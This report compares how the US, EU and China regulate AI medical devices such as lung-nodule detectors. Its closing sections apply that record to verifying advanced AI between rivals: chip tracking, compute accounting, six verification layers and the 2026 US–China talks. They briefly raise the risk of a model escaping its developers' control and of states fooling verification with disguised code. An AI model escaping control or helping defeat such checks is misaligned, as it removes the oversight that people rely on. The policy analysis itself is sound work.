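The newer standards deal with AI itself. The IMDRF's draft cites a 2023 guide on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, a 2024 standard on managing data quality and a 2023 standard on the quality of AI systems. The last two apply to AI in every sector. They help a company organise its work but don't specify how much a box drawn by the software must overlap one drawn by an expert to count as a correct detection.

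Chinese bodies have led the drafting of some newer standards. China's National Institutes for Food and Drug Control, part of the NMPA, led work on two that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022. IEEE 2801 covers the quality of datasets for medical AI, and IEEE 2802 defines terms for evaluating AI devices. The IMDRF's draft does not list either standard in its references.

### Newer efforts

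The draft is the IMDRF's main AI project of 2026. The committee approved the work in September 2024 and released the text in April 2026 for 90 days of public comment. The draft follows a device through eight steps, from planning to withdrawal from use, and lists the risks at each step. Some of these risks are new to the forum's work, such as doctors losing skills because they rely on the software, or a device getting worse because another company changed the general-purpose model inside it. The IMDRF says the draft is neither regulation nor guidance. It also says, as it did of the risk framework twelve years earlier, that the draft does not imply convergence between jurisdictions.

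The World Health Organization (WHO) assesses regulators and publishes a list of authorities that smaller countries can use to decide whose approvals to rely on. At the IMDRF's meeting in March 2026, the WHO presented a policy that extends the scheme to devices, and in July it released its first interim list of device authorities, according to RAPS's *Recon*. The list does not oblige countries to accept any regulator's approvals. Its effect on the three large systems would be indirect. A country that relied on both the FDA and the NMPA would be treating them as equals, although neither regulator treats the other that way.

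The FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs, agreed on principles for using AI in drug development on 14 January 2026. The principles include data governance, risk-based testing and human-centred values, Ropes & Gray report. The FDA had withdrawn the IMDRF's clinical evaluation text only days earlier, so the withdrawal was probably not a retreat from international work in general. But the agreement covers drugs, not devices, and includes only two agencies that already cooperate closely, without China.

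### Does soft agreement become binding?

The IMDRF's terms of reference define convergence as a voluntary process that makes further and closer cooperation possible. Some evidence supports this view. The forum's risk framework started as a text that expressly classified nothing, but it became the model for European guidance, and the wording of EU law may soon be close to it. ISO 13485 went from a voluntary standard to part of American regulation. The shared audit programme, in which several regulators use one inspection of a company, began inside the forum and now has its own governance.

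Sceptics see agreed principles as a substitute for commitments. Craven (2025), in *Experts*, reports that an article by Ghafur and colleagues in *The New England Journal of Medicine* found that most countries agree on how to use and regulate AI in health care but have made "few formal commitments". David Blumenthal, a contributor to the article, expected uncertainty about American policy to make cooperation harder. Regulators also have an incentive to prefer principles to commitments. By endorsing a common text, a regulator can satisfy companies that want similar rules everywhere and still change its mind, as the FDA did in January.

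Both sides are partly right. IMDRF texts and technical standards have become law, but only domestic law. If the EU enacts the new Rule 11, the rule will create no obligation to China or the US, and the EU could change it without consulting either. The audit programme is the optimists' strongest example, but it doesn't include all of China, the EU and the US. Thirteen years after the forum defined software as a medical device, the three have not turned any of its AI documents into an obligation to one another.

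There is also little support for the stronger claim that soft agreement prevents binding agreement. Nothing suggests that China, the EU and the US would have negotiated a binding deal if the IMDRF had not existed. The forum may have achieved as much as was possible.

The IMDRF's newest document on cooperation is a "playbook" for reliance, in which one regulator uses another's assessment but makes its own decision. The EU reports that it has implemented the playbook, and China and the US report that they have done so partly. This is a better test of whether soft agreement leads to closer cooperation. An early sign that it does would be a published review report in which an NMPA reviewer cites an FDA assessment of a nodule detector, or an FDA reviewer cites an NMPA one.

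## Why does approval in one market not count in the others?

A nodule detector that works well in one country can be a nuisance in another, even if nobody changes a line of its code. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, counted scan by scan. Among 1,000 people of whom one in five has a nodule, it correctly marks 170 of the 200 scans with nodules and wrongly marks 80 of the 800 without. That makes 250 alarms, of which 68% are right. Among 1,000 people of whom only one in fifty has a nodule, it correctly marks 17 scans and wrongly marks 98, so only about 15% of its alarms are right. If p is the share of scans with nodules, the formula is:

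share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Radiologists in the second group have to dismiss almost six false alarms for each real nodule, and some will probably stop paying attention to the boxes. A regulator there could reasonably refuse software that another regulator was right to approve.

This calculation justifies only a fairly small demand, though, because a regulator that trusts the 0.85 and the 0.90 only needs to know p at home, and hospitals can supply that without a trial. The share also depends on the setting, not just the country. A centre that screens healthy employees and a cancer ward in the same city can differ more than Shanghai and Boston do. China's nodule guideline, in the copy published by Situcro (2024), tells makers to state whether the software is for check-ups, outpatient clinics or wards, and which patient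 ages and regions it is for.

A new test makes more sense when the sensitivity or specificity might change. Scars from old tuberculosis can look like nodules, and tuberculosis is far more common in China than in the US. If the scars cut the detector's specificity to 0.80, only 52% of its alarms in the first group would be right, and nobody could find this out without running the software on Chinese scans. The test could still be small, because if the specificity in China is really 0.90, the maker needs only about 108 scans without nodules to show that it is above 0.80.

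### Who accepts foreign trial data?

Before 2018, foreign device makers had to run an additional trial in China even if their international trials had included ethnic Chinese patients, according to FDAnews' *CFDA Issues Guidelines for Using Foreign Device Trial Data* (2018). In January 2018 the Chinese regulator published a guideline on accepting overseas trial data, *接受医疗器械境外临床试验数据技术指导原则*. Under it, makers must submit all the data from a trial, and the foreign hospitals must accept inspection by Chinese officials. Reviewers then consider whether differences in technical requirements, patients or medical practice could affect the result.

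The guideline gives examples of differences that matter. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood by shining light through the skin, so its accuracy can depend on skin colour. A test that identifies types of hepatitis B virus may have been validated abroad, where other types are common. Of the nine types worldwide, B, C and D are the usual ones in China.

In such cases the maker can reanalyse its data for the relevant patients or run a supplementary trial. Ju, Liu and colleagues, who work at China's device evaluation centre, explain in *Acceptance of overseas clinical trial data of medical devices for pre-market registration* that this trial can take place in China or abroad. They say that for most devices it is not hard to see that the differences have no clinical importance, so the maker need not prove this for each one. Lawyers writing in Mondaq's *China FDA Releases Guidance On Acceptance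 Of Foreign Medical Device Study Data* were less optimistic, and expected that a difference with possible clinical significance would usually mean a study in China.

American law has a similar rule. Since 2012, the FDA has had to accept foreign data if the applicant shows that they are adequate by the agency's own standards. The FDA's *Acceptance of Clinical Data to Support Medical Device Applications and Submissions* (2018) lists the main conditions. The trial must follow good clinical practice, which includes review by an independent ethics committee and informed consent, and the FDA must be able to validate the data on site if it needs to. The FDA also considers whether the results apply to American patients and medical practice. The regulation on FindLaw makes this an explicit condition for premarket approval based only on foreign data.

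In principle, a company can use one study in both the US and China. If a maker had a good American reader study of its nodule detector, it could submit that study in China with a small added test on Chinese scans, as long as the reviewers agreed that the readers, scanners and definition of a nodule were comparable. The guideline encourages makers to discuss this with the evaluation centre before they apply.

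### When does the demand stop being scientific?

A demand for local data is scientific if the regulator can name a difference that might change the result and asks for a study that could detect the change. The oximeter and hepatitis examples meet this standard. China used to demand a local trial regardless of the international evidence. That demand mostly fails the standard, although differences between hospitals could have justified some of the trials.

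BioPharm International's *FDA Nixes Approvals Based Only on Foreign Data* reports that the FDA objected to Tyvyt, a cancer drug its sponsors had tested only in China, because the trial did not reflect the racial diversity of the US population. The agency also wanted a comparison with the treatment that American patients already receive. The second objection is stronger, because a drug that beats an outdated treatment may still be worse than the current one. The first is convincing only if there is reason to expect the drug to work differently in different groups. The FDA has no absolute rule against relying only on foreign data, and in 2023 it approved another Chinese cancer drug, toripalimab, for a rare cancer of the nose and throat after trials in Asia.

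It also matters whether the regulator demands the same of domestic companies. China does fairly well here for nodule software, because Chinese makers must collect scans from all the main regions of the country. The American record is harder to judge. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 2023, the public summaries gave the study sites for 18.4% and the patients' demographic make-up for 4.5%, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. The confidential files may hold more, but a Chinese company won't learn much from its American competitors' summaries about how representative its scans have to be.

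Unnecessary local trials delay treatment, and the best figures on this come from drugs. Under rules issued in 2007, China required an additional trial with at least 100 pairs of Chinese patients for drugs already approved abroad. *Can the accepting foreign clinical data policy improve innovation investment* reports that of 291 new drugs the FDA approved from 2004 to 2014, China approved 79 (27%), on average three years after the FDA did. The trials can't explain the whole gap, since some companies probably never applied.

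Accepting foreign approval too readily can also be risky. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes FDA clearance as a "de facto passport" that companies use to sell AI devices in poorer countries, where regulators have less capacity to check them. Its main example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments and agreed with local experts in only 12% of gastric cancer cases in China and 33% of cases in a Danish group. The article describes Watson as cleared in the US, which is doubtful, and disagreement with local doctors isn't necessarily an error, because Chinese and American doctors use different drugs for gastric cancer. The example does show that medical advice can fail to transfer even when patients have the same disease. A program that only draws boxes around nodules should transfer more easily.

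### Each regulator answers at home

The law in each market requires a separate decision, even if a reviewer finds the foreign file entirely convincing. A 510(k) needs a predicate that is legally on the American market, so a detector sold only in Europe can't serve as one. In the EU, a certificate has to come from a notified body designated under the MDR, unless a treaty says otherwise. In China, the NMPA decides on imports itself, although FDA approval or a CE mark can support the application (Ho, 2023, *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance*).

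The same laws determine who gets the blame. If the FDA cleared a nodule detector because Chinese reviewers had approved it, and the detector then missed cancers in the US, Congress would question the head of the FDA, since it couldn't question the Chinese reviewers. An official who relies on another country's judgement therefore risks being blamed for mistakes that nobody at home could have prevented, while the savings go mostly to companies and the benefits to patients who will never know that they got a product sooner.

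European certificates also don't come from a government, so to rely on them the FDA would have to trust 51 notified bodies and the national authorities that supervise them. The case of the French breast implant maker PIP illustrates the risk. In 2000, after inspecting PIP's factory, the FDA sent the company a warning letter about its manufacturing. PIP kept its CE mark, which rested on the work of the German notified body TÜV Rheinland, for another ten years, until French authorities discovered in 2010 that it had been filling implants with unapproved silicone. The case doesn't prove that notified bodies are careless in general, because PIP deliberately deceived its assessors and the FDA's letter concerned a different type of implant.

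MedTech Europe's *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026) reports that Australia has reduced its recognition of the CE mark and that Brazil has ended it. MedTech Europe blames the complexity of the MDR and the uncertainty around its introduction, but it is lobbying for simpler rules, so its explanation deserves some caution. The European Commission's proposal to revise the MDR would add a chapter on international cooperation, which MedTech Europe says the present law lacks.

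China has made small exceptions to its requirement for national approval. Hospitals in the Boao Lecheng pilot zone in Hainan can use some foreign devices before they are approved nationally, and makers can submit the resulting data when they apply for registration. *Use of real-world evidence to support regulatory decisions on medical devices* explains how the NMPA judges such data, including whether they are representative, complete and accurate. In Guangdong province, designated hospitals in nine cities can apply to import urgently needed products from Hong Kong and Macau, and the province's January 2026 catalogue lists 70 devices. Both schemes limit use to particular hospitals, so officials know where each device went.

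### Scans that can't easily cross the border

A company that accepts all these demands may still have trouble moving the data. China treats health information as sensitive personal information. Under rules from 2024, a company that sends such data on 10,000 or more people abroad in a year needs a security assessment by the national internet regulator. For fewer people, it normally needs either a certification or a standard contract filed with the authorities. Anonymised data don't count as personal information, but a scan is only anonymous if nobody can trace it back to the patient, and a head scan can reveal the patient's face.

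China also restricts the export of human genetic resources, meaning samples such as blood and tissue, and the genetic information derived from them. Foreign organisations need a Chinese partner to collect these in China. Under detailed rules that took effect in July 2023, clinical and imaging data don't count as genetic information. The restrictions are therefore a serious obstacle for software that predicts disease from DNA, but hardly affect a nodule detector.

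Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has also restricted transfers of bulk sensitive data to China and five other countries, or to companies under their control. Health data counts as bulk when it covers more than 10,000 Americans, and human genome data when it covers more than 100. The rule applies even if the company has removed names and encrypted the files. It exempts trials that the FDA regulates and data that a foreign regulator needs to approve a device, provided the company removes direct identifiers.

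The exemptions allow most of the testing. A reader study with 300 scans is far below the thresholds anyway, and an American maker can send its trial data to the NMPA. But the rule would prohibit a Beijing company from licensing 20,000 Americans' CT scans to train its detector. The company would then have to develop the product mainly on scans from elsewhere, so it would be more likely to do badly on American patients. This strengthens the scientific case for a separate American test.

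Chinese data law could also obstruct inspections. It forbids organisations to give foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies data stored in China without official permission. It isn't clear whether this covers FDA inspectors who want to compare a trial report with the original scans, but a hospital might reasonably hesitate to share them. The FDA won't accept foreign data if it needs to validate the data and can't.

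### The dispute over purchasing

In June 2025 the EU excluded Chinese companies from public medical device contracts worth more than €5 million. It also limited Chinese inputs to 50% for other winning bidders. The Commission had found that 87% of China's public tenders for devices discriminated against imports. China responded in July 2025 by excluding European companies from government purchases of devices above 45 million yuan, or a little over €5 million. European firms' subsidiaries in China are exempt, and other foreign bidders may not fill more than half the contract with European products.

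These measures limit who may sell to public hospitals and do not assess whether a product is safe. They do not cancel a Chinese nodule detector's CE mark or a European one's Chinese registration. A software licence usually costs much less than €5 million, so the limits would mainly affect detectors sold with scanners in large contracts.

The dispute can still reduce the number of products approved in both markets, because a company that expects to lose the largest contracts has less reason to pay for a local trial. So far the Chinese market for devices in general remains open to foreign products. In 2025 the NMPA approved 6,040 registrations for imported devices, 42.6% of its total, according to Cisema's *China NMPA Releases 2025 Medical Device Registration Data Report* (2026). That percentage overstates the foreign share because the total leaves out domestic Class II devices. But thousands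 of registrations are evidence against the idea that separate approval is only a way to keep foreign companies out.

### One audit for several regulators

Regulators do rely on one another in a narrower area, the inspection of companies' quality systems. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), a company has one audit instead of a separate one for each country. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists the members as the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US. They tested the program in a pilot from 2014 to 2016.

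The member regulators assess and recognise auditing organisations, which are mostly private. The company chooses one and pays it. The auditor checks the company against ISO 13485 and the specific requirements of each member country where the company sells. It grades every fault on a common scale from 1 to 5, and must warn the regulators within days if it finds a very serious one. Each regulator then uses the report under its own law. The FDA can accept it in place of a routine inspection, while Canada makes the programme compulsory for all but the lowest-risk devices.

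Suppose the auditor finds that a maker of nodule software records complaints about missed nodules but never investigates them. The company gets one finding to fix, and all the regulators concerned can read about it. The regulators share this judgement about how the company works, but the audit doesn't establish how many nodules the software finds, so the company still needs a separate clearance or approval in each country.

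*MDSAP Updates and Possible Requirement in Brazil* (Levy, Pilgrim and Loh, 2026) reports that 7,357 facilities were taking part by June 2025, 4.2% more than a year earlier. This is good evidence that companies find the programme useful, although many have to join because Canada requires it. Other countries can become affiliates, which use the reports but don't take part in decisions. The FDA lists seven affiliates, including South Korea, Mexico and Taiwan. Malaysia also became one in September 2025, according to the Medical Device Authority's *Recognition of the MDA as an Affiliate Member of the MDSAP*.

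The EU is only an official observer of the audit programme, as are the UK, Singapore and a WHO programme. Observers can make suggestions and raise concerns, but the members' council makes the final decisions (Bouchra, 2026). European guidance already lets notified bodies take the programme's audit reports into account when they plan their own yearly inspections. Officials are now comparing the programme's requirements with the EU's and developing a single report template for both. MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026) says this will still take time, and asks companies to let European officials watch combined audits. The association wants the EU to become a full member. At a meeting in June 2026, the UK and South Korea expressed interest in joining the council.

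China is not a member, observer or affiliate of the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP). A factory in Beijing can have an MDSAP audit, and the FDA can then skip its routine inspection there, but the Chinese authorities will still inspect the factory. It isn't clear that China has ever wanted to join. Taiwan's status as an affiliate might make joining politically awkward, and Chinese companies that export already get most of the benefit.

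### Relying on the FDA, and an agreement that failed

*UK and US Regulators Strengthen Partnership on MedTech and AI Oversight* (Werner, 2025) reports that the UK plans to go further than shared audits by letting devices with a 510(k) clearance, a De Novo classification or a premarket approval reach the British market faster. The change is due in 2027. An American nodule detector could then use its FDA clearance to shorten the British process. This would be reliance rather than mutual recognition, because a British approval wouldn't give a company a similar shortcut in the US. The two agencies are also creating reciprocal liaison posts but will continue to decide independently, according to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026*.

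Relying on another country's approval makes sense for a smaller market like Britain. If the British process is slow or expensive, an American company may not apply, and British patients lose a useful product. The FDA would gain less from doing the same, because most companies want to sell in the US whatever it demands. It is hard to imagine the FDA, the NMPA and the EU relying on one another, since each controls a market that companies don't want to give up.

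The EU and the US once tried mutual recognition for devices. Under an annex to their 1998 agreement, European bodies would inspect factories and review certain 510(k) files for the FDA, while American bodies would do assessments under European law. The FDA would still have made the final decision on each 510(k). A three-year transition period was supposed to build confidence between the two sides, but the device annex never became fully operational.

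One built-in problem was that assessors had to apply foreign law. A German notified body would have had to decide whether a device was substantially equivalent to an American predicate, a test that European law doesn't use. The FDA would have had to make sure it could trust private assessors chosen by other governments.

The annex on drug factories in the same agreement also stalled, but the EU and the US rewrote it in 2017. The FDA assessed the member states' inspectorates one by one and recognised the last of the 28 in July 2019. The two sides now normally rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but they still approve the drugs separately.

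### What the successes had in common

The audit programme and the revived drug annex both deal with a fairly narrow question, whether a factory or company follows good procedures. The regulators already had similar written rules on this. The failed device annex also covered whether a product was good enough, and the two sides had different laws on that.

The regulators also checked the people whose work they would use. In the drug annex they assessed one another's inspectorates, and in the audit programme they jointly assess the auditors. The audit programme depends on private assessors, so they don't seem to be the obstacle in themselves. But its members recognise them jointly and hold them to one set of rules, whereas each EU country designates its own notified bodies.

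No regulator had to give up the final decision. The FDA can still send its own inspectors to a factory with a perfect audit report. This probably made joining much easier, but it can't be enough by itself, because the FDA would also have kept the final decision under the 1998 device annex. The arrangements also saved regulators work, since each inspection they could skip freed staff for another factory.

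China already meets some of these conditions. It uses a national version of ISO 13485, and it carries out factory inspections abroad that it could avoid. But it would have to let foreign officials assess its inspectors or auditors, and the other regulators would have to open their own systems to Chinese officials. The UK, by contrast, had worked with the FDA for years before it planned to rely on American decisions.

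## What does this show about verifying AI safety across borders?

China and the US have both belonged to the IMDRF, a voluntary forum of device regulators, since 2013. Both use versions of the same risk analysis standard, and both compare how radiologists perform with and without nodule software. This suggests a hopeful argument about advanced AI, meaning general-purpose models like those behind chatbots and automated agents. If rivals can coordinate on AI that detects cancer, perhaps they can also coordinate on checking whether a much more capable model could escape its developers' control or help someone build a weapon.

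### How far does the argument go?

Medical device regulators have cooperated across borders for years, which is the best evidence that their work could help countries cooperate on advanced AI. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) kept working through trade disputes, American restrictions on chip exports and the war in Ukraine. Its members also agreed on documents about AI, and China endorsed machine learning principles that American, Canadian and British officials had drafted. Negotiators on advanced AI would therefore start with some shared vocabulary and with officials on each side who know how the other works.

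Sceptics can answer that these officials use common terms but don't accept each other's decisions. No study has found a device that China, the EU or the US approved on the basis of another's approval. When Han and Ceross trained a model on American and Chinese risk classes, it misclassified nearly all of the EU's Class I devices. The FDA could also drop an agreed IMDRF text without breaking any promise. If the US doesn't accept a Chinese approval of software that draws boxes on scans, it would be unlikely to accept a Chinese certificate for an advanced AI model.

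The sceptics describe the record correctly, but it is weaker evidence of whether countries will cooperate on AI safety. The FDA has little to gain from relying on Chinese reviewers, because a nodule missed in Shanghai harms nobody in Boston. A model that helped someone make a dangerous virus could harm people in both cities, whichever country built it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) lists such shared risks first among the reasons why rivals cooperate on strategic technology. One of its examples is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, although their countries had no agreement on approving medical products.

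Cooperation on medical devices therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation on security. The record on devices suggests only that technical officials can agree on terms and methods despite political hostility.

### Why medical devices are the easier case

A nodule detector's sensitivity has a clear meaning because the device has one job and experts can mark where the nodules are. No panel of experts can decide whether a general-purpose model would help a terrorist, so testers use substitutes such as exam questions or simulated attacks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) warns that proving a model scores below some limit on a risk test doesn't prove that the limit removes the risk, which has to be established separately. Generative medical devices already have a milder version of this problem.

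Device companies also want approval, so they show the regulator their test results. A laboratory that trains a model for its own use, or for an army, has no such reason to open its records. Even models on public sale may not legally need approval. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a survey last updated in October 2025, found no US federal law or regulation that applied to systems like large language models.

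Regulators can easily enforce their rules when they control access to a market, because a company that fails the review can't sell there. This could also work for some advanced AI, since the EU can penalise a developer that sells a model there without following the AI Act. It works badly when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because anyone can then download them. Market control doesn't work against a government that secretly breaks an agreement, because the government isn't seeking approval to sell a product.

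Nodule software also has almost no military value, so publishing its sensitivity figures doesn't help any army. Testing advanced models carries more security risk. Bucknall and colleagues point out that to estimate the damage a model's hacking could do to a country's networks, researchers may need detailed knowledge of those networks. Test methods can also improve the models being tested. To find out the most a model can do, evaluators look for ways to draw out its best performance. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks. A government that shared its best methods of this kind would help its rival build stronger models.

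### Companies answer to governments, but governments rarely answer to each other

Nearly all the verification in the device record is safety verification, in which a government checks a company, as when the NMPA reviews a Siemens nodule detector. The record contains almost no verification of agreements, in which one state checks another.

The closest case is the FDA's assessment of European drug inspectorates. But the inspectorates wanted to pass, and nobody was looking for something a government had hidden. The only penalty for failing was that the FDA would go on inspecting the factories itself.

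When a company hides something, device regulators can miss it for years, as they did with the implant maker PIP. A state would probably be harder to catch, because it could use its intelligence service and secrecy laws to hide a violation.

Arms control is a better model here. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. Everyone uses certified sensors with a fixed resolution, and the observed country can inspect the aircraft before takeoff. The treaty lets a rival see enough to check what matters and little else. Device regulators have never had to design a system like this, because companies give them the files.

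Some agreements need no checking. In the early 1960s the US shared basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised firing of nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. An accidental explosion would have endangered both countries, so neither had a reason to cheat. Checking becomes essential when a country could gain by secretly breaking an agreement, for example by continuing to train models above a certain size after both sides had agreed to stop.

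### What rivals can work on at the least risk

Bucknall and colleagues assess four kinds of joint technical work for four risks: advancing dangerous AI abilities in general, helping the rival more than oneself, exposing secrets about other technology, and giving the rival an opening for sabotage. They conclude that research on verification methods and shared protocols are easier for rivals to cooperate on than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations.

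The paper bases its view of verification research on the difference between discovering something and confirming it. An assessor who asks what data a model learned from may uncover secrets, but a verifier only needs a yes or no on whether it learned from a particular declared dataset. Research on how to get that answer is unlikely to make anyone's models more capable. However, inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security, and a rival could build a hidden weakness into a jointly designed tool and later use it to fake compliance. The paper suggests developing such tools in public and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw.

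Protocols are written procedures that mostly record what all sides already know, so rivals reveal few secrets by writing them together, as long as they avoid sensitive subjects. The main worry is that governments and companies use standard-setting to favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues say this has happened with Chinese telecommunications standards, but they regard such misuse as the exception.

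Sharing infrastructure, such as a computing cluster, is riskier because people can use it for almost anything, including developing harmful systems. Joint evaluations are also riskier because each side may need privileged access to the other's models. But some evaluations would be fairly safe to share, such as tests of whether a model produces false or biased content, or of how it behaves in different languages.

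These are expert judgements about risk, and the paper deliberately leaves open how much good each kind of cooperation would do. The safest subjects may not be the most useful, since a joint test for biased content wouldn't reveal much about whether a model can attack a power grid. It is also much easier to cooperate on research into verification than to let a rival inspect, so two governments could spend years designing an inspection method together without ever admitting each other's inspectors.

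The record on medical devices fits this ranking fairly well. Regulators made the most progress on definitions and written methods, which resemble protocols, and the least on accepting one another's evaluations.

### How could one state check another?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking AI chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may soon be able to spread one training run over many small sites. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they let the inspectors in. Alternatively, chips could prove their location by how quickly they answer signals from servers around the world, but someone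 who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the answer.

The next step is to check what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of all its work and shows that too little time is left over for a forbidden training run. Suppose a centre has 10,000 chips, and an agreement bans training runs of more than 2 million chip-hours. (The numbers are for illustration.) In 90 days the centre has

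10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours

and inspectors have to account for more than 19.6 million of them, or about 91%. That seems manageable for one centre. But if ten such centres each leave 5% unexplained, each has only 1.08 million spare chip-hours, while together they have 10.8 million, which would be enough for five forbidden runs if the centres can work together efficiently.

The register could also be false, so a verifier would rerun some of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. Suppose the country disguises its forbidden run as 200 ordinary jobs. If the verifier reruns a random 1% of all jobs, the chance of missing all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. At 5%, the chance falls to about one in 29,000. Sampling works well here, as it does in a trial of nodule software, but only if a rerun always exposes a false entry. Nobody arranges the nodules in a trial to defeat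 the test, but a country could design code and data to fool the reruns. Baker and colleagues list detecting such code and data as an unsolved problem.

Baker and colleagues divide the whole task into two parts. A verifier has to confirm that the uses of computing power a country declares are what it claims and follow the rules, and also that there are no undeclared uses. Drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, they propose six "layers" of checks, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

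| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips record traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work adds up | Needs separate trusted computers to rerun work |
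| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Adversarial, and hard for third parties to check |

To go undetected, a violator would have to evade every layer of verification. If each of the six layers had an even chance of catching a violation, and they worked independently, all six would miss only one violation in 64. But governments could introduce only the last three with little preparation, and these would miss one in eight. Whistleblowing and interviews could also fail together, because both depend on someone talking. If those two always failed together, the three layers would miss one violation in four. Violators could probably evade the layers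 that use hardware until researchers make substantial progress, according to the paper.

Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion. Most of the methods they examine would need years of research before they could be used, though they estimate that one design for a tamper-proof device attached to existing chips could be ready for testing in under two years. They are still hopeful, because a government that can't measure a data centre from a distance can send people to look at it if it is given access.

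That substitution is politically difficult. It isn't clear that Chinese law would let a hospital show its original CT scans to FDA inspectors, and a data centre that holds an advanced model is far more sensitive than an archive of scans. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will from the outset. They note that countries might not need an agreement, at least in the short term, if the US kept its lead through export controls and good security. Baker and colleagues warn that careless checking could leak secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, so they limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

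### What exists at the end of 2026

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. Bucknall and colleagues report that an international network of institutes then ran a pilot exercise using British and Singaporean testing software. On the ladder of agreement between regulators, this joint testing reaches shared evidence, which medical regulators rarely achieve so directly. But OpenAI cooperated with the o1 tests and didn't need the institutes' approval to release the model. The network's exercise also didn't test cooperation between rivals, because the partners were friendly and China was not a founding member.

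China and the US do cooperate in research. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than in any other country, though most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Both governments also took part in the international scientific report on AI safety, whose interim version appeared in May 2024.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.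 Both arrangements are safety verification, and they give outsiders a closer view than most reviewers of nodule software get. Each laboratory chose its own evaluators, as a European device maker chooses its notified body, but the evaluators can't keep a product off the market as a notified body can.

### The talks between China and the US

AI came up at all three meetings between Presidents Trump and Xi in 2026. In Beijing in May, the delegations planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said it was extremely important for the US to keep its lead in AI.

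In September, days before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other of AI incidents. The two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the Chinese commerce ministry's account of the first formal dialogue on AI, which took place within the countries' trade consultations. The presidents then agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) covers the agreement in three sentences.

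ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical sentences published by the two governments, but where the Chinese text has "AI", the White House wrote "super intelligence" or "SI", its preferred term for AI. The difference is probably harmless, because both governments seem to mean the same technology, but an agreement that set limits would need a definition both could apply. Device regulators had a common definition of software as a medical device within about two years of founding the IMDRF.

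CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw some value in the September summit despite its lack of breakthroughs, because working groups can stop disputes from escalating. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange is close to the kind of work that Bucknall and colleagues consider least risky, but it wouldn't tell either government how the other's models had performed.

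The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention this agreement, and neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

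The omission may mean little, since official accounts of summits are selective and the two countries had already agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's account is right, the new understanding extends that idea to other military decisions. It would be very hard to check, because the human might only press a button, and a weapon's software can run on a small computer, while Baker and colleagues' six layers only cover projects that use thousands of chips. The promise is therefore useful mainly if both armies would want to keep it anyway.

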